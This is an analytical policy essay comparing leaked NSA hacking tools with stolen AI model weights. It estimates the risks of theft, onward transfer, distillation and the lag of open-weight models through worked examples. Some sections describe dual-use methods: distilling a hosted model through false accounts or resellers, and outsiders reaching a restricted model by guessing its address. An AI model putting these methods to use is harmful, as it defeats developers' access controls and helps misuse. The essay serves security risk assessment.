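Symantec found that the espionage group Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar before the NSA tools were published. Buckeye used it against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and against a Belgian educational institution an hour later. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

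Buckeye's version of the tool differed from the one the Shadow Brokers later published, and Buckeye installed it with its own exploit. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. Symantec found less support for the other explanations, that Buckeye got the tool from a poorly secured NSA server or from a rogue insider. Buckeye disappeared in mid-2017, but someone kept using its exploit and backdoor with different malware until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had changed its methods or passed the tools to an associated group.

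| Date | Who had the tools besides the NSA |
|---|---|
| From about 2013 | Whoever stole them |
| March 2016 | Also Buckeye, with its own version of one tool |
| August 2016 | Anyone, for the first tools published |
| April 2017 | Anyone, for the Windows tools, including EternalBlue |

In June 2016, the thief had the NSA's tools and Buckeye had one of them, but almost no other attacker did. A planner who asked only whether the tools had leaked would have said no, which was wrong for those two. Outsiders could not easily have corrected that answer because, as a Symantec director told CBS News, Buckeye had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

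### How model weights differ from hacking tools

| | Hacking tools | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small programs | Up to terabytes for a frontier model |
| Computers needed | An ordinary computer | A group of specialised chips |
| Whether a patch ends the danger | Yes, wherever people install it | No |
| Whether the owner can trace a leak | It can recognise the tools, but may not find the thief | It can probably recognise the model, but may not find the thief |
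| What the holder gains by secrecy | Targets stay vulnerable | A lead over rivals, and perhaps the chance to steal again |

Size makes a model harder to steal than a hacking tool, though it may not stop an insider. Martin gathered 50 terabytes over two decades, as much data as 25 copies of a two-terabyte model. Size matters even less after a theft, because a connection of 100 megabits per second can send two terabytes in under two days.

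Hardware does more to limit the spread. By Zhang's figures for chip price and memory, a two-terabyte model would need 25 chips, costing $1 million, though renting the chips or compressing the model would be cheaper. A small government or a rich criminal group could manage this, but most lone actors probably could not. A published model would therefore reach attackers more gradually than EternalBlue did.

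Stolen weights look worse than stolen exploits when it comes to patching. Everyone who installed Microsoft's update closed the flaw that EternalBlue used, no matter how many people had the exploit. No update does this for a stolen model that can look for new flaws or give advice about biology. Defenders can fix the flaws the model finds, and better models will make it less valuable, but it will keep the capabilities it had when it was stolen.

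A state can also use a stolen model without exposing it, because the weights can stay in a guarded data centre while only the answers leave. The NSA had to leave its tools on outside servers and run them against its targets, which may be how the Shadow Brokers and Buckeye got them. This difference is a good reason to think that a careful state would keep a stolen model to itself for longer than the NSA kept its tools.

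### Whether a state would publish a stolen model

The NSA case can be compared to the theft of an AI model in two ways. If the NSA stands for the AI developer and the Shadow Brokers for the thief, the case is about whether thieves publish what they steal. If the NSA stands for a state that already holds a stolen model, the case is about whether intelligence services can keep dangerous files to themselves. The second comparison is stronger because it doesn't depend on who the Shadow Brokers were.

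Schneier tried to identify the leakers by elimination. A whistleblower would not have waited three years, and criminals would have used the tools for profit. Israel and France could have hacked the NSA but would not have risked angering the United States. That left Russia and perhaps China. But he could not explain why either would publish tools that were "much more valuable if kept secret", since Russia could have used them to detect NSA operations and attack other countries. One theory was that Russia wanted to warn President Obama not to retaliate for its hacking of the Democratic Party. Another possibility was that an ordinary hacker had stumbled on Martin's collection, in which case no state chose to publish the tools.

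A state would have some of the same reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, that a model is most worth stealing before its release, especially if it speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a lagging country steals a model that makes its own research five times faster. Publishing the model would give every rival the same help. Developers who learned of the theft might also tighten their security, and the thief might not get a second chance.

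A state that steals a model has, in one respect, less incentive to keep it secret than a state that steals hacking tools. Publishing an exploit leads people to patch the flaw, which ruins the exploit for everyone, including the thief. A published model still works, so the thief loses only the advantage of being its sole holder. That advantage shrinks as other models catch up, so the state loses less by publishing as the model ages. The Shadow Brokers likewise released the Windows tools only after Microsoft had issued its patch, though nobody knows whether the patch influenced them.

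Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen American model because it would hurt them diplomatically if the world learned they had taken it. The developer could recognise its model, for instance by training it to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase. But recognising the model does not identify the thief. The NSA's tools were recognisable too, and ten years later the public still doesn't know who released them. To connect a published model to a state, the developer would need evidence from the break-in, or a different hidden mark in each copy it stores.

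The diplomatic consequences also vary by country. Bossert admitted that the United States had already tried almost everything to pressure North Korea and had little room to do more. A government in that position has less to fear from being exposed than one that trades heavily with the United States.

Some states might have reasons to publish a stolen model. A country that expected to lose the AI race could hurt the leading company's business by giving its best product away. If it did so anonymously, its own companies could then use the model without admitting to a theft. But publishing would also arm the country's enemies and any terrorists at home who could get the hardware to run the model. According to Bossert, WannaCry hit people in Russia and China badly because their computers were less well defended. The risk of harm at home seems a strong deterrent to publishing a model that helps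 with biological weapons, and a weaker one for a model whose main use is commercial.

### Sales, proxies and second thefts

A copy can also spread without a state deciding to publish it. Banerjee considers a sale to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but doubts that the market is large. Only countries competing to build advanced AI would want the weights, and they would pay little if open-weight models were just a few months behind. A sale would at first give the weights to only one more state, but that state might then fail to protect its copy.

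Hacking tools already have buyers. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools. Between 2022 and 2025, he stole several of them and sold them to a Russian broker. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the company lost $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The US Treasury says a Russian firm, Operation Zero, acquired eight stolen tools and resold them to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026).

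Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a more recent case, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. By the summer, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year Chinese criminals had put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these groups but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits.

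*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites press reports in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. Schneier says an employee seems to have sold Coruna to the Russian government. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* is more cautious and notes that how it leaked remains unclear.

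In January 2024, Apple fixed the flaw that Google first saw the Coruna kit exploit, so all three groups were attacking phones whose owners had not updated them. Holders may pass tools on more readily when the tools have lost much of their value. If states treated models the same way, they would mostly pass on old ones. That would limit the harm from cyberattacks, because defences improve, but it would help much less with a known biological weapon, because a model good enough to help a novice this year will still be good enough in three years. The extra risk would then depend on whether people could already download something equally helpful.

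A state that wants deniable attacks is more likely to give the model to proxies than to sell it. North Korea used intermediaries for WannaCry, according to Bossert, and Buckeye may have given its tools to an associated group. The state could lower the risk of losing the model file by running the model itself and passing on only the answers, but the proxy would still benefit from an unfiltered model.

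The remaining routes are careless storage and a second theft. Martin kept secret files in a shed, and Schneier thought the Shadow Brokers might have hacked Martin, which would mean the same material was stolen twice. A copy of a frontier model stolen by a state would attract other intelligence services, especially those that had failed to break into the developer, and could also tempt the staff who ran it. The state may protect the copy better than the developer did, but every extra laboratory or contractor with access makes that harder.

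Anyone who got a copy by these routes could offer it to lone actors as a paid service. Banerjee argues that a thief could not profit from selling public access, because a company such as OpenAI can run models more cheaply. That is probably true for ordinary customers. But criminals might pay far more for answers the developer's own service refuses to give, so a small illegal service could survive without competing on price. It would still have to stay hidden, which is partly why Anthropic thought such a service unlikely.

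### Why the case does not give a rate

The NSA case makes it hard to argue that the chance of transfer is close to zero. One of the world's most capable intelligence services lost files it had strong reasons to protect, possibly by several routes, and other states used them to do great damage. States that steal models will often be less careful than the NSA. The case is weaker evidence that states publish what they steal, because the Shadow Brokers, who published the tools, may not have been a state.

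A single case can't show how often hacking tools pass from states to everyone else. Suppose a planner treated every possible rate as equally likely at first, then counted the NSA leak as one random trial that ended in a transfer. The 95 percent range for the rate would still run from 16 to 99 percent. Even that range would be misleading, because the NSA case was not a random trial. It is famous because the tools leaked, and nobody outside government can list the collections that stayed secret.

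Adding more cases does not solve this. The NSA's tools, the tools Williams sold and Coruna make three leaks, or two if Williams sold Coruna. Three leaks would be 15 percent of all comparable collections if states and their contractors had held 20, but 1 percent if they had held 300. These rates lead to different decisions in the worked estimate of the known weapon, and the public record gives no reason to prefer either. The number of leaks is also uncertain, because some transfers stay hidden, as Buckeye's did for two years.

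The speed of transfer varies too. About three years passed between the theft of the NSA's files and their first publication, while Coruna went from a surveillance customer to criminals in less than a year. The figure should also be higher for a government that lends its tools to contractors than for one that keeps the weights in a single guarded building.

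## Mythos Preview, copied models and the time a model stays withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to some outsiders and withheld it from everyone else, whereas the NSA had meant to keep its hacking tools to itself.

Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a few weeks, it found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

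On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix software flaws first. It also needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

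In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it opened three tiers of access to qualified security professionals.

### Permitted use and stolen copies

A Glasswing partner sends its requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. By default, Anthropic keeps the data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. A partner may face fewer filters than the public does, but it does not have its own copy of the weights. A planner therefore needs to estimate separately, for each class of attacker, the chance that it gets in through someone else's permitted access and the chance that it steals the weights.

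Permitted access is easy to withdraw, unlike a stolen copy. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic under export controls to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

A model withheld from the public can have the same weights as a released one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the more widely available Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. A thief who copied Fable 5.2's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.2.

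### The outsiders who got in on the first day

A small group in a private Discord channel began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess partly on details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

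Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later. The group was still using the model then, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did.

There is no sign that anyone took the weights, but the incident raises doubts about a policy that depends on choosing users carefully. The group seems to have had few resources and, leaving aside its member on the inside, would probably count as OC1 or OC2 on RAND's scale. The harm stayed low because of the group's aims. A criminal gang with the same contact might have used those two weeks to look for flaws to exploit.

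Adding partners gives defenders more help but also gives outsiders more ways to reach the model. If each partner had an independent 1 percent chance a year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 40 percent with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic could close each gap it found, so the harm would depend largely on how quickly it found them.

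### How distillation copies an ability

Another company can copy part of what a model does without reaching its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. When the student's developer has no access to the teacher except as a customer, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer opens accounts with the company that sells the teacher. If that company bans it, it may use false names or resellers.
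2. It sends a very large number of questions that cover the skills it wants.
3. It collects the answers and discards bad ones, for example by running any computer code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to give the same answers to the same questions.

In the last step, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(answer | question) over the collected examples, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. The student gradually learns to answer similar questions too.

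Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cites the 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean that gave distillation its name. There, the student model learned from the teacher model's full set of probabilities, such as 90 percent for "dog" and 9 percent for "wolf", which carry more information than a single answer. An outside customer usually sees only the text and needs more examples to make up for the missing probabilities.

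The student's developer still needs computing power, engineers and a reasonably good model to start with. It also can't directly copy answers that the teacher refuses to give, so safeguards on a hosted model limit what spreads through distillation. Withholding a model prevents ordinary customers from copying it, but a dishonest partner still could.

### Six accused companies and a narrowing gap

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies named the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests.

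The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to the Associated Press (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the agencies advised American developers to share what they learned about such campaigns and to alter their answers to suspected copiers. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude.

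China rejected the accusations. According to TechRadar, its embassy in Washington had denied similar ones earlier in the year, saying that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously. Paganini (2026) points out in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that distillation is a legitimate and widely used technique. But the American complaint is mainly about disguised access on a very large scale.

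It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped. The agencies describe it as the core of the companies' strategy, which implies that it helped a great deal. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If they are right, that could help explain how Chinese models have been catching up so quickly, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But distillation probably does not fully explain the newest models' performance. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, ahead of 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A model distilled from several others can beat one of them, but Moonshot also put far more computing power into its own reinforcement learning,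 in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

What the copier does next matters more for misuse risk. An intelligence service has reasons to keep stolen weights secret, but a company that competes by publishing its models will pass on whatever it has copied. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all publish weights. If any of them copies a dangerous skill and leaves it in the published model, every attacker class can get that skill, and the chance of onward transfer for that part of the original model is close to 1.

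### How many months behind the open models are

Most criminals cannot get Mythos-level hacking ability until someone publishes a comparable model, so the delay between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long withholding works. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay for general ability. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the same index to the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

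Other researchers have made similar comparisons for hacking alone. They include the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

| Open-weight model | Skill compared | How far behind |
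|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | General | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | General | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | General | 175 days |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures give the delay on the day each model's weights came out, when it is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 by 3 December, because it was still the best open-weight model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average for general ability since January 2026.

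Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so the figures leave out any time a developer spends withholding a model. Anthropic first offered the public Mythos-level ability, behind filters, in Fable 5. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around 9 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A planner can use the hacking delay of six to seven months to estimate when criminals would get something comparable to Mythos Preview. The estimate is early October to early November 2026 if the delay is counted from 7 April, or early December to early January if it is counted from Fable 5. The withheld period is therefore about six to nine months.

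The later end looks more likely. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. If it was six or seven months behind the closed models, it would match those of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's forecast in June was later still. It expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after the April launch, and not all of them would publish the weights.

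The delay may shorten or lengthen. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by the time of GLM-5.2. But Chinese developers have also begun to delay releasing their models' weights. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3 and gave selected partners access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

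### When general parity is not parity in hacking

Open models have already caught up with Mythos-level ability by general score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, above the 323 Fable 5 reached in June. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The evidence on hacking is less clear, so the general score alone doesn't show that criminals can now download an equal of the withheld model.

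Its predecessor, Kimi K3, shows how far the two can differ. K3 was only about three months behind in general ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, compared it with the best closed models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own commands on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

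K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could still threaten small, poorly defended organisations.

Distillation may explain part of this gap, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One possible reason is that American models answer most coding questions but refuse many requests to attack software, so anyone copying them would get far fewer examples of hacking.

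Moonshot deliberately widened the gap for K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

| Model | Share of tasks solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting real flaws |
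|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) takes these figures from Moonshot's announcement. Removing hacking skills doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, and reduced the marginal risk of publishing it. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have done better on this test than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. As released, it scored lower, so a criminal looking only for hacking ability had little reason to switch to it.

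General training improved K3.1 Pro's hacking much more than Moonshot's removal of hacking material reduced it. The model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which launched only about three months earlier. A model that gets better at writing and testing ordinary software seems to get better at breaking it too. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to retrain the model on hacking material, and may recover some of the missing 9.5 points.

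Hacking skills also spread at different speeds. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building working exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An attacker needs both skills, so the date that matters is when an open model catches up in the skill that spreads more slowly. K3.1 Pro's makers say it remains behind the best closed models at exploiting flaws.

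### Marginal risk before and after an open release

In this example, a planner assumes that top states have Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026 and that a comparable open-weight model appears on 7 January 2027. All the numbers in the table are also assumptions. The harm is a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital or a public utility. As before, e is exposure, m is the number of serious attempts a year by a class that has the model, and u is the model's uplift for each attempt.

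| Attacker class | e until 7 January | m | u | Added attacks per year until 7 January | Added attacks per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top states | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Criminal groups | 0.02 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Lone actors | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 0.15 | 3.1 |

From April to January, Mythos Preview adds attacks at a rate of 0.15 a year, or about 0.11 over the nine months. States are responsible for two-thirds of them. When the comparable model comes out, every exposure rises to 1 and the rate rises to 3.1 a year. Criminals and lone actors account for nearly all of the increase.

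On the same day, the marginal risk of the stolen copy falls to about zero, because anyone who has it could download an equally good model. The marginal risk of the open model is 3.1 − 0.15, or 2.95 attacks a year, and none of that comes from states that already had Mythos Preview. A planner who tracked only the marginal risk of the theft would miss the roughly twentyfold rise in total danger.

Setting every exposure to 1 assumes that criminals and lone actors can run the open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so few people could run it at home. But ordinary companies can host an open-weight model for paying customers, while anyone selling access to a stolen one must do so secretly. An open release would therefore probably reach lone actors faster than a leak of the same model would.

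The second date also limits the harm from onward transfer. If a state leaked its copy on 7 May 2026, everyone would have the model eight months early, which would add about two attacks (2.95 × 8/12). A leak on 7 December would add only about 0.25. For harms like this, the chance that a state loses its copy matters most in the first months after the theft.

### Whether a few months are worth having

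One objection to separate exposure estimates is that they are pointless if the delay is short, because everyone will soon have the ability anyway. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this kind of objection to the argument over restricting Mythos. It discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believed that anyone could limit powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions.

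Even if they are right, the months before that happens have value. In the example, publishing Mythos Preview's weights on 7 April would have added about 2.3 attacks by 7 January, compared with 0.11 if Anthropic withheld them. If defenders also used those months to fix enough flaws to halve the uplift for every class, the rate after January would be 1.55 attacks a year instead of 3.1 for as long as the improvement lasted.

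Glasswing's early results suggest that defenders can find many flaws in this time. By June, its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. But a system stays exposed until its flaws are fixed, and Anthropic acknowledged that the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting fixes installed.

A fix can even help attackers, because its code is often published before the update is ready and they can work out the flaw from it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to click once. Unless defenders shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, they will lose part of the benefit of finding flaws early.

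The delay also starts again with each new model. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for the best open-weight model. If this pattern continues, there will always be abilities that a state could steal but criminals can't yet download. If a planner stopped estimating exposure separately for each class of attacker because one model was about to lose its lead, they would need to start again for its successor.

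The delay helps more against some harms than others. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but nine months is a short time to develop a vaccine and make enough of it. Defenders could still use the time to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders or outbreak monitoring. These measures would probably reduce the danger from a known biological weapon much less than nine months of repairs would reduce the danger from a hacking model, so the objection is stronger for biology.
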